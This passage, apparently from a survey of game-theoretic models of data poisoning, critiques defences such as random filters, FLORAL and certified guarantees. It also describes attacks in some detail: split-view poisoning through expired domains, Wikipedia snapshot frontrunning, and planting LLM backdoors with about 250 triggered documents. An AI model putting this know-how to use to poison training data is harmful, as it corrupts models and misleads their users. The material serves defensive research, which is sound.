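Lu and colleagues conclude that a model is more robust if the learner moves before the attacker, even without a defence. Their test procedure makes this hard to accept. They fix the poison and then train the tested model from scratch, and they describe no other procedure for the learner-led case. If they used the same one there, the learner moved last in both cases, and the experiment compared two ways of computing poison rather than two orders of play.

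A learner that had really committed to its parameters would have been immune to later poison. In the averaging example, if the learner fixes its estimate at 0, the estimate stays there wherever the attacker puts its three points. Such a learner could lose accuracy only through precautions it had taken beforehand, so an accuracy drop of 2.56 points on logistic regression is hard to reconcile with a learner that moved first and then kept its model.

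The result would also be unsurprising if the learner gained nothing by leading. The attacker-led algorithm searches for poison that does the most damage after retraining, which is almost exactly what the test measures. Poison designed for a different game should usually do worse on that test. Lu and colleagues suggest that the MaxUp defence failed partly because their attacker moves first and anticipates the learner's retraining.

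It is also unclear how the learner-led poison was computed. The paper calls the reversed case analogous, but exchanging the players' roles in TGDA doesn't work with the losses it gives. The attacker's ordinary gradient and Hessian are both zero, and the learner's total gradient would require the inverse of that Hessian.

Lu and colleagues don't specify the algorithm, the losses or the variation between runs for this comparison. They may have given the attacker a different loss, or simply updated the learner before the attacker in each round. The second would be odd, because the updates alternate either way and the sequences would differ only at the start and end. That seems too small a change to more than halve the drop on the convolutional network. The instructions for their code, *TGDA Attack*, describe a script that trains the clean model, runs the attack and tests the result, and mention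 no learner-led option. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026), which adapts this code to test a different way of computing gradients, keeps the attacker as leader.

The differences are also no larger than those from changing the solver's settings. On logistic regression and the fully connected network, the learner-led drops fell within the range of attacker-led runs with different numbers of steps per round. On the convolutional network, the learner-led drop was still larger than in an attacker-led run that skipped the generator's initial training.

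A fair test would have the learner commit to a training rule, such as a filter with a fixed threshold, because poison can still affect the parameters the rule produces. The attacker would compute its poison against that rule, and the learner would then apply the rule unchanged. The test would compare this learner's loss with that of a learner who inspects the poisoned data before choosing a rule. In the game with two filters, the learner who commits loses 3 and the learner who waits loses 2, so moving first makes the learner worse off.

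## What should a learner do if it expects poisoning?

A learner that expects poisoning can commit to a training rule before it collects data, or collect the data first and then look for poison. A rule chosen in advance has to work against every attack the learner expects, and an attacker who knows the rule can plan around it. A learner that waits can fit its response to the attack, but only if it recognises the poison.

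*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training, which is different from sorting them into commitments and responses. For example, a filter that cleans the data before training is a commitment if the learner set its threshold before seeing the data, and a response if the learner set it afterwards.

*SAGE* (2026) describes a response in which someone inspects a small sample of the training data after the attack and marks each example as clean or poisoned. The method then searches the rest for examples that resemble the poisoned ones. The attacker moved before anyone drew the sample, so it can't know which examples the learner will use for comparison. The paper makes no claim about an attacker who does know them.

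### A filter the attacker cannot predict

The filter game of Ou and Samavi extends the two-filter example to a continuous range of filters. The attacker has $N$ poisoned points and decides how many to place at each distance from the centre of the clean data. The learner picks a radius $\theta$ and discards every point further out. Neither sees the other's choice. If the attacker puts $n_i$ points at distance $r_i$, its payoff, which is also the learner's loss, is

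$$U = \sum_{r_i \le \theta} n_i\,E(r_i) + \Gamma(\theta).$$

Here $E(r)$ is the harm done by one surviving point at distance $r$ from the centre. It grows with distance and is zero or negative near the centre. The second term, $\Gamma(\theta)$, is the harm done by discarding clean points, which grows as the filter tightens.

With one rare exception, no fixed pair of choices is stable in this game. If the filter is loose enough for some harmful poison to pass, the attacker's best response is to put all its points exactly at the filter's edge. The learner can then tighten the filter slightly and remove all the poison while losing almost no clean data. If the filter is so tight that nothing inside it can do harm, the learner can loosen it as far as the nearest harmful point and recover some clean data without letting in harmful poison. The exception Ou and Samavi allow is when the distance at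 which poison starts to do harm coincides with the distance at which further filtering stops benefiting the learner. They consider this very rare, so they formally claim only that a pure equilibrium is "very unlikely to exist".

A mixed equilibrium does exist. If the learner draws its radius at random, a poisoned point at distance $r$ survives with probability $P(\theta \ge r)$ and does an average harm of $P(\theta \ge r)\,E(r)$. In equilibrium this product is the same at every radius the learner uses. If one radius offered the attacker less than the others, the attacker would avoid it, and the learner could loosen that filter and keep more clean data. Poison at the tightest radius, $r_{\min}$, always survives, which fixes the probabilities:

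$$P(\theta \ge r) = \frac{E(r_{\min})}{E(r)}.$$

For example, if a point at the edge of a loose filter does twice as much harm as one at the edge of a tight filter, the learner uses the loose filter half the time. The learner's average loss is then $N E(r_{\min})$ plus the average of $\Gamma$ over the filters. Ou and Samavi's algorithm fixes the number of filters, computes their probabilities from this rule, and adjusts the radii by gradient descent to lower the average loss.

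They tested it on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, with an SVM and an attacker who could manipulate 20% of the training data. The attacker knew the possible filters but not which one the learner would draw.

| Number of filters | Share of data each filter removes | Probability of each filter | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8%, 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 5.8%, 9.4%, 16.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.4% | 86.1% |

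Ou and Samavi report that both mixtures beat every fixed filter against an attacker who knew that filter. Adding a fourth or fifth filter made little difference. The third also added little, half a point or about 7 of the 1,381 test emails, and they do not report how much the results varied between runs.

The two rows of probabilities are also hard to reconcile. By the equilibrium rule, the first row implies that poison at the edge of the 15.7% filter does 0.51 times as much harm as poison at the edge of the 5.8% filter. The second row implies a factor of 0.50 for the 9.4% filter, but poison at its edge should do more harm than at the edge of the 15.7% filter because it is further out. The estimates of $E$ could be noisy, or the algorithm may have stopped too early.

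### Can a learner really filter at random?

A learner can easily draw a random threshold, but it needs $E$, $\Gamma$ and $N$ to choose the right probabilities. Ou and Samavi estimated $E$ and $\Gamma$ by attacking their own model under a series of fixed filters, and acknowledge that this is only an approximation. They also assume that the learner can locate the centre of the clean data because only a small part of the data is poisoned. This assumption is strange when the attacker controls 20% of the data, since Steinhardt and colleagues had already used poison to shift the estimated centres.

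Each time the learner trains, either mixture removes about 10.5% of the data on average, whether or not anyone attacks. Ou and Samavi found that filtering lowers accuracy even without an attack.

The equilibrium also concerns an average over many draws. A company that trains one model draws only once, and with the two-filter mixture it has a 51% chance of getting the loose filter. If it draws again whenever it dislikes the result, it no longer follows the equilibrium probabilities.

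Some learners can't keep a threshold secret. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) studies a system that collects computed results from many machines and accepts them only if they agree closely enough. The acceptance threshold is in a smart contract, a public program that anyone can read, so the adversary knows it before sending anything. The collector therefore moves first by fixing a threshold, and it assumes that the adversary will pick the most damaging of its best responses.

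### FLORAL: training while an attacker flips labels

In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) consider an attacker who changes labels but not inputs. In their method, FLORAL, the learner leads with a kernel SVM, and a simulated attacker responds by flipping the labels that most influence the SVM.

A kernel SVM classifies an input by comparing it with the training examples. The kernel $k(x, x_i)$ measures similarity. For the kernel used here, it is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. Each example votes for its own label with a weight $\lambda_i$ between 0 and a limit $C$, and examples with positive weights are the support vectors. With $K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j)$ and labels $y_i = \pm 1$, training solves

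$$\min_\lambda\; \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda_j y_i y_j K_{ij} - \sum_i \lambda_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i y_i\lambda_i = 0,\;\; 0\le\lambda_i\le C.$$

In principle, the attacker flips the labels of the $k$ examples with the largest weights. In the algorithm, it lists the $B$ examples with the largest weights and flips $k$ of them at random. With weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, $B = 2$ and $k = 1$, it flips either the first or the second label. Given the flipped labels $\tilde y$, the learner takes one step:

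$$\lambda \leftarrow \Pi\big(\lambda - \eta\,(\tilde Q\lambda - \mathbf 1)\big), \qquad \tilde Q_{ij} = \tilde y_i\tilde y_j K_{ij}.$$

The vector $\mathbf 1$ consists of ones, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest weights that satisfy the constraints under the flipped labels. The attacker then chooses again.

The attacker maximises the total weight of the flipped examples rather than the learner's loss, so the game is not zero-sum. Bal and colleagues argue that an attacker who maximised the loss would choose examples far on the wrong side of the boundary, which are easy to spot.

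### What the convergence theorem assumes

Bal and colleagues prove that if training starts close enough to an equilibrium and the step size is small enough, the weights stay close and converge to it. They assume that the attacker has a unique best response at the equilibrium, so the $k$th largest weight can't tie with the next. A small change in the weights then doesn't change the attacker's choice, so the learner faces an ordinary SVM problem with fixed labels.

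But ties are common in a kernel SVM. Every example inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary has a weight of exactly $C$, so with noisy data many examples can share the largest weight. The algorithm also flips labels at random, so the labels can keep changing even when the weights don't. The theorem describes a version without this randomness.

The proof also has a gap. It measures distance by the largest difference in any one weight and relies on each small step shrinking that distance. With the kernel in these experiments, this happens only if each example's similarities to all the others add up to less than 1, which is implausible for hundreds of points close together. The argument works with Euclidean distance if no two inputs are identical, so the local result still holds.

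A further result guarantees convergence from any starting point, but under a much stricter condition. The smallest experiment had 500 training examples, but with its step sizes and numbers of flips, the condition would require more than 28,000 support vectors with weights strictly between 0 and $C$.

Bal and colleagues use the term "Stackelberg equilibrium" for a pair of weights and flipped labels in which each is optimal given the other. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. A learner acting as a Stackelberg leader might do better by choosing weights that steer the attacker towards less harmful flips, but FLORAL's update treats each round's labels as fixed.

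### How well FLORAL works

The smallest experiment used Moon, an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. Bal and colleagues flipped the labels of points far from the boundary of a linear classifier. The figures are final test accuracies, averaged over five runs.

| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.6% (weighted SVM) |
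| 5% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 96.4% (weighted SVM) |
| 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% (clustering filter, weighted SVM) |
| 15% | 91.7% | 82.3% | 87.1% (adversarially trained network) |
| 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 85.3% (adversarially trained network) |
| 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% (SVM with relabelling) |

FLORAL's advantage appears only when at least 15% of the labels are wrong. Its accuracy was higher with 15% of labels flipped than with 10%, so differences of about a point may mean little. Bal and colleagues also calculate that FLORAL undid 25% to 35% of the flips, so a learner can use it after an attack as well as before one.

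On IMDB film reviews, they used the language model RoBERTa to turn each review into 768 numbers and trained the SVMs on those.

| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Best other SVM-based method | RoBERTa alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.13% | 91.13% | 91.15% | 91.10% |
| 10% | 90.39% | 90.39% | 90.39% | 90.31% |
| 25% | 88.96% | 88.86% | 88.88% | 86.12% |
| 30% | 88.01% | 87.92% | 87.97% | 83.57% |
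| 35% | 87.13% | 86.60% | 87.00% | 80.53% |
| 40% | 86.36% | 85.84% | 85.94% | 77.17% |

Most of FLORAL's improvement over RoBERTa comes from the SVM rather than the simulated attacker. With 40% of the labels flipped, replacing RoBERTa's own classifier with an ordinary SVM adds 8.7 points, and FLORAL adds another half point. Bal and colleagues seem to have extracted the features from a RoBERTa model trained on correct labels. If so, all the SVMs benefited from correct labels that a learner with poisoned labels would not have.

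### When attack and defence both cost something

A learner may also decide that a defence isn't worth using. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which the attacker chooses whether to attack and the learner chooses whether to defend. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and share model updates instead of the data. Here vehicles train a network to tell genuine safety messages from falsified ones. The attacker controls some of the vehicles and alters a tenth of their genuine examples to resemble falsified messages, so that the trained network accepts falsified messages of that kind. To defend, the learner searches for examples whose features don't fit their labels, then relabels or removes them.

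Let $r_A$ be the attack's success rate without the defence and $r_D$ its lower rate with the defence, so the defence reduces the success rate by $\Delta = r_A - r_D$. Attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by $c_A$ and defending lowers the learner's by $c_D$, both in the same units as the success rates. If both players choose at the same time, the equilibria are as follows.

| Equilibrium | Condition | Attacker's payoff | Learner's loss |
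|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence | $c_A \le r_D$ and $c_D \le \Delta$ | $r_D - c_A$ | $r_D + c_D$ |
| Attack only | $c_A \le r_A$ and $c_D \ge \Delta$ | $r_A - c_A$ | $r_A$ |
| Neither | $c_A \ge r_A$ | 0 | 0 |
| Both act at random | $r_D < c_A < r_A$ and $0 < c_D < \Delta$ | 0 | $c_D\, r_A/\Delta$ |

Defence without attack is never an equilibrium, because a learner that expects no attack does better by not defending. When both players randomise, the attacker attacks with probability $c_D/\Delta$ and the learner defends with probability $(r_A - c_A)/\Delta$.

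Sagduyu and colleagues measured attack success rates on a public collection of vehicle messages. Without the defence, attacks succeeded more often as the attacker controlled more vehicles. The defence kept the success rate low and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered messages. The payoffs in their model combine these measured rates with assumed costs, which are free parameters.

Suppose $r_A = 0.8$, $r_D = 0.2$, $c_A = 0.5$ and $c_D = 0.3$. Then the attacker attacks half the time, the learner defends half the time, and the learner loses 0.4 on average. If the learner could visibly commit to defending slightly more often, it would deter the attack, as in the earlier filter example, and lose only about 0.15, the average cost of running the defence.

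Sagduyu and colleagues conclude that a stronger defence shifts the system towards no attack, but their formulas support a weaker claim. "Neither" requires $c_A \ge r_A$, and the defence doesn't change either value. Lowering $r_D$ can replace constant attacks with occasional ones, but it can't produce a fully attack-free equilibrium when $c_A < r_A$.

### Training against simulated poison

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) had earlier attacked neural networks during training, as FLORAL does. It created poisoned images, mixed them into the training batches, and reported that the resulting classifiers withstood a variety of attacks. The more common form of adversarial training, which alters inputs without simulating a poisoner, fared less well in two other 2021 papers. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* found that it helped but didn't restore clean accuracy. Even without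 poison, it cut a ResNet-50's validation accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* designed poison to counter adversarial training and made that defence ineffective.

Later work prepares for several attacks at once. In *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023), the learner first trains a defence policy in a simulator against a random mixture of attacks, then adjusts it during real training, in the minutes it spends waiting for the devices to reply. A final defence acts on the finished model. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) includes a version in which the learner maximises its average performance over a distribution of attacks that it has designed itself. A learner that performs well on average still has little protection against an attack that it thought unlikely or didn't think of.

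*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly objects to defences that simulate attacks, arguing that defenders rarely know what the harmful data will look like, that a fixed simulation can't cover every later attack, and that min-max training takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. The paper promotes a rival method that needs no simulation, but the evidence from 2021 supports at least its point about later attacks.

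A learner can also simulate a game in which the attacker moves first. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) sets up such a Stackelberg game over graphs, where the learner tries to identify groups of closely connected nodes. Its algorithm updates the attack and the defence in turn until both converge.

Researchers have also tested whether defences hold up when attackers know how they work, with mixed results in 2026:

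- *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), on text summarisation, found that an adapted attack reduced the share of poisoned examples its filter caught from 90.4% to 73.8%. A separate check on the trained models still flagged all the poisoned ones, though the average score of 8.1 was not far above the alarm threshold of 7.5.
- *TraceGuard* (2026), on models that combine images and text, found that some adaptations weakened the attack itself, to below 10% success even without the filter.
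- Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report a poison that survived 11 defences acting on the data, including one that had another model paraphrase every example.
- *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences meant to stop people from fine-tuning a released model for harmful purposes, and argues that such defences erode when the attacker simply trains for longer.

Draganov and colleagues claim that a learner can't filter out their poison, even knowing exactly how the attacker inserted it. If so, modeling the choice of filter threshold as a game doesn't help, because no threshold separates poison from clean data. They recommend also examining the model's internals and auditing the model after training.

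### If the learner has the wrong attacker in mind

A learner that solves one of these games has to assume how much poison the attacker has, what the attacker wants and how rationally the attacker behaves. The consequences of an error depend on which assumption is wrong.

Irrational attackers are the smallest problem in Ou and Samavi's game because it is zero-sum. If the learner has the right values for $E$ and $N$, a poisoning point does at most $E(r_{\min})$ harm on average, wherever the attacker places it, so an attacker who makes mistakes does no more harm than a perfect one.

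The vehicular game gives no such protection. In the example with $c_A = 0.5$, the learner's random choice leaves the attacker indifferent between attacking and staying away. If the attacker always attacks, the learner's average loss rises from 0.4 to 0.65. A learner that always defended would lose at most 0.5. The loss can be even larger when the learner expects no attack. If it believes $c_A$ is 0.9, it won't defend, and an attacker who has lower costs or doesn't care about them will make it lose 0.8.

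*Beyond Best Response* (2026) studies a similar problem in cyber deception, where a defender misleads an intruder about a network. The defender moves first, and the attacker then tends to choose better options but doesn't always choose the best. In a small test network, the defender's payoff was −48.94 against a perfectly rational attacker, −47.34 against a nearly random one, and −51.19 against one somewhat more rational than that. A less rational attacker can therefore be better or worse for the defender, so assuming perfect rationality isn't always the cautious choice.

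The poison budget matters in all of these games. If Ou and Samavi's attacker has twice as many points as the learner expected, the poison contributes twice as much to the average loss. The probabilities remain correct for the chosen radii, because they depend only on ratios of harm, but the radii are no longer the best ones. Bal and colleagues found that simulating a large budget made FLORAL less accurate on clean labels, but larger budgets worked better on heavily poisoned data. For the Moon tests, they tried several budgets and reported the best. A real learner would have to choose a budget without knowing how many labels are wrong.

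A defence may fail if the learner wrongly guesses the attacker's goal or method. The harm $E(r)$ in the filter game is a loss of overall accuracy, so the equilibrium offers no guarantee against a backdoor that leaves overall accuracy unchanged. FLORAL is designed for flipped labels, not altered inputs, and its advantage varies even among label attacks. When an existing attack called alfa flipped 10% of the labels on Moon, FLORAL's final accuracy was 90.2%, while an SVM that relabelled examples by their nearest neighbours reached 95.4%. When alfa flipped 25%, FLORAL did better, with 76.3% against the SVM's 74.0%. These attacks were not designed against FLORAL, and Bal and colleagues warn that its performance may vary in other settings.

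### Guarantees that don't depend on the attacker's goal

With a certificate, the learner doesn't have to guess what the attacker wants. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) describes certified robustness as a proof that no poisoning strategy can do more than a stated amount of harm. In the averaging example, the certificate is that three poisoned points can't move the estimate by more than 0.291, even if the attacker behaves irrationally. The certificate still depends on the attacker's budget, since six poisoned points could move the estimate by 0.566.

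*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) provides certificates for models trained by gradient descent. It assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, data, starting parameters and training settings, and it covers attackers who can change a few examples by any amount. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* aims for certificates that are both sound and complete, meaning that it certifies a model if and only if no allowed attack could break it. Because both papers assume an attacker with full knowledge, their guarantees also hold against less informed attackers, but they may greatly overstate the harm those attackers could do.

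*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) applies worst-case analysis to a learner that trains on one task after another. The learner chooses penalties that limit how its model changes, in a zero-sum game against an attacker who knows the current model. According to the paper, adversarial training generally lacks formal guarantees, but the paper's own analysis requires limits on how many tasks the attacker can poison and how strongly.

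Timing can also invalidate a certificate. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* notes that even the closest earlier work assumes an attacker who poisons a stored data set all at once. An attacker who watches a model learn from a stream of data can choose each new poisoned point after seeing the effect of the last.

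## Which order do real data pipelines follow?

The attacker-led model assumes a single exchange, in which the attacker fixes the poison, the learner trains on it, and the game ends. A real pipeline fits the model if it passes three tests:

- Timing: the attacker fixes all the poison before training starts.
- Response: the learner reacts to the data only by training on it.
- Prediction: the attacker can work out, at least roughly, what model the training will produce.

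If a pipeline fails the timing test, the attacker can react to the model, so the learner may be the leader. If it fails the response test, the learner has moves the attacker didn't account for, such as filtering. If it fails the prediction test, the attacker still moves first but gains little from it, because it can't plan for a reaction it can't predict.

### Buying expired web domains

Most research on poisoning assumes that the poison is already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get it there. Many large datasets of captioned pictures are lists of web addresses and captions. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion entries, and the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the curators distribute only the lists, so anyone who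 wants to train on the pictures has to download them from the original sites.

Those sites may have changed hands in the meantime. A web domain expires when its owner stops paying for it, and anyone can then buy it. The new owner can return any picture it likes when a learner requests the old one. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the learner see different pictures at the same address. The attack takes three moves:

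1. The curator publishes the list.
2. The attacker buys domains on the list and replaces the pictures.
3. The learner downloads the pictures and trains on them.

The attacker therefore follows the curator and leads the learner. Following the curator helps the attacker, who can see from the list which addresses to buy and which caption goes with each. Someone who posts poison elsewhere on the web doesn't know whether a scraper will find it.

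The table shows how much of each collection was open to this attack. The figures in the last two columns are lower bounds.

| Collection | Entries | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
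| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |

For $60 a year, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 pictures. Older lists are generally more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to build, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

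These shares are far below the 3% that Lu and colleagues gave their attacker. In a collection the size of LAION-400M, 3% would be about 12 million pictures. The expired domains on that list held only 0.71% of the entries, so they could not supply that much poison alone.

A targeted attack needs much less poisoned data. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, then trained a model on it to match pictures with captions. They couldn't change the captions, so they replaced pictures whose captions already suited the attack. The trained model gave a chosen picture the label they wanted 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

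Split-view poisoning passes the timing test, because each learner finishes downloading its copy before training. It passes the response test only if the learner doesn't check its downloads. The targeted attack easily passes the prediction test, since the attacker need only expect the model to associate pictures with their captions. An attacker who wanted to lower overall accuracy would have to know much more. For instance, learners often train on only part of the largest lists, and the attacker can't tell which part a learner will use.

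Carlini and colleagues also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already used the attack, and found none.

### Checking that the pictures haven't changed

A curator can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file changes the code, so the learner can recompute it after downloading and discard any picture whose code doesn't match. An attacker would then have to plant its picture before the curator visits, without having seen the list.

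After Carlini and colleagues contacted the curators, six collections, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, began publishing hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. But three large collections released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

Checking hashes also makes the learner discard a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, most of them probably for harmless reasons such as resizing. To guard against an attack that nobody has yet seen in use, a learner that required a match would lose 62% of the pictures still available.

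### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

An attacker whose change to a page will last only a short time needs to know when the curator will copy the page. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead offers regular snapshots, which developers use for training. It starts a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the software copied it. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning attack" for an edit timed to land just before the page is copied.

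The software copies articles in order of their ID numbers and at nearly the same pace each time. If the snapshot starts at $t_0$, the attacker can estimate when it will reach article $i$ from the previous snapshot:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + \big(t_i^{\text{prev}} - t_0^{\text{prev}}\big).$$

If the previous snapshot reached an article after six hours, the next one should too. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time, which was uncertain by about 30 minutes.

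The attacker has to make the edit before the snapshot, but an editor may undo it first if it comes too early. About 32% of reversions take more than an hour. Allowing for both risks, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get poison into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expect rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures. Wikipedia is also a small part of most training sets for language models. It makes up 1.5% of the Pile, a large text collection, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.1% of the Pile.

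In this attack, the curator has committed to a timetable that the attacker can observe. The curator could instead randomise, as the learner does in the filter game. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours and editors took 2.5 hours to catch a bad edit, a single edit would have about a 10% chance of reaching the snapshot. The curator could also take the last move by holding the snapshot for a day and applying corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. On the English edition, extending the review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues describe both remedies only as proposals.

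### Why a learner can afford to wait

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that slightly change a person's photos so that a face-recognition model trained on them won't recognise the person in ordinary pictures. The person who alters and posts the photos is the attacker in this game, and the company that scrapes them is the learner. The attacker has to move first, because they can't recall a photo once someone has scraped it. The researchers argue that this makes the protection hopeless.

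In their version of the game, the company collects photos in many rounds and keeps them all. One way to formalise the argument is to let $A_t$ be the set of training methods the company knows at time $t$, and $w_a(x)$ the model that method $a$ produces from altered photos $x$. If $\ell$ measures the model's errors on ordinary photos and the company uses its best method, the protection that remains is

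$$V_t(x) = \min_{a\in A_t}\,\ell\big(w_a(x)\big).$$

The company can learn new methods without forgetting old ones, so $V_t(x)$ can fall over time but can't rise. Similarly, in the averaging example, an attacker who places its points at 5 gets past a filter that discards everything beyond 5, but a learner who later adopts a limit of 3 removes them all. To be safe, the attacker would have to plan for the strictest filter that anyone will ever use.

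This pipeline fails the response test because the company can choose its training method after collecting the data. It also fails the prediction test because nobody can simulate a method that doesn't exist yet.

### The face-recognition experiments

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, only one person altered their photos in the training set, and they altered all of them. The model then tried to identify that person in unaltered photos. An ordinary model was wrong 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool used to alter the photos, compared with 8% for people who had altered nothing.

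A company that knows about the tools can run them on other people's photos, since both are publicly available. It can then train a model to treat a person's altered and original photos alike. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this, the error rate for protected people fell to the average for everyone else. They also trained a detector that recognised altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall.

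A company that knows nothing about the tools can still get around them by switching models. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, seriously harmed only the model its designers had used to develop it. A stronger version from April 2021 worked against several older models, but failed against both the newer face-recognition model MagFace and a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but not the adapted CLIP.

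These results are weaker evidence for waiting than they first appear. The tools failed against models that their designers hadn't planned for, but not all of those models were newer than the tools. MagFace dates from March 2021 and CLIP from January 2021, so both predate the stronger version of Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. A side experiment tests the effect of time more directly. The researchers altered images to fool four leading classifiers from 2015. The images also fooled other classifiers of that period, but had almost no effect on later ones. However, these images were inputs to trained models, not poisoned training data.

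A test that mixed the two versions of Fawkes gives better evidence that an owner can't make up for old photos by posting better-protected ones. One model's error rate was 100% when all of a person's photos carried the newer, stronger version, but 6% when half carried the older one. Posting even one unaltered photo also reduced the protection considerably.

More recent work on unlearnable examples fits the same pattern. Li and colleagues' BAIT withstands the mild JPEG compression that undoes most of GUE's protection against a pretrained network. But BAIT doesn't help an owner who has already published pictures with GUE's noise, because the learner can keep those copies and compress them.

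Waiting is especially effective for faces because they change slowly. A model trained on photos of a person at 20 can still recognise them at 30. A learner who needs current prices or news can't wait ten years for a better method, and a company with a product to release may not be able to wait even one year. The experiments may also have made the company's task easier by using curated photos with only one protected person at a time. But only the company's first guess counted, whereas police could work through a list of 50 candidates.

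### How many documents does it take to poison a language model?

Language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can post. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data.

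The poison was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that these models process. The researchers measured the attack by the rise in perplexity, which is high for text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

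The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. Larger models trained on more text, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, a 0.1% share would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, over 600 times as many as the attack needed.

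Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. In another, they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

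### Should a budget be a number or a share?

The poison fraction $\varepsilon$ measures poison as a share of the data, which is right for some attacks. In the averaging example, three points at 10 move the average of 100 clean points by 0.291, but they would move the average of 10,000 by only 0.003. The threshold for Gradient Canceling is also a share, because the poison has to cancel the gradient of all the clean data.

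A backdoor probably behaves differently because its trigger rarely appears in clean text, so adding clean documents has little effect on what the model learns to produce after the trigger. An attacker who wants to make the model worse in general has to work against every clean document that improves it. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so their results don't show that 250 documents would damage a model's ordinary performance.

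A study should therefore report the number of poisoned examples, their share of the data, and the attacker's goal. Reporting only the share makes a backdoor on a large model look harder than it is, while reporting only the number makes indiscriminate poisoning look easier than it is.

### What the attacker can predict about a language model

Poisoned web pages pass the timing test, at least for a single round of training. The pipeline fails the response test, however, because, as Souly and colleagues note, the attacker chooses its examples first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

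Because the number is nearly constant, the attacker doesn't need to predict how large the model or its training set will be. It still has to guess how much of the poison will get through the developer's filters. These experiments didn't measure that, because all the poison was already in the training data. If a filter lets through a share $s$ of the poisoned documents and the attack requires 250, the attacker has to post about $250/s$, which is 2,500 documents if a tenth survive and 25,000 if a hundredth do.

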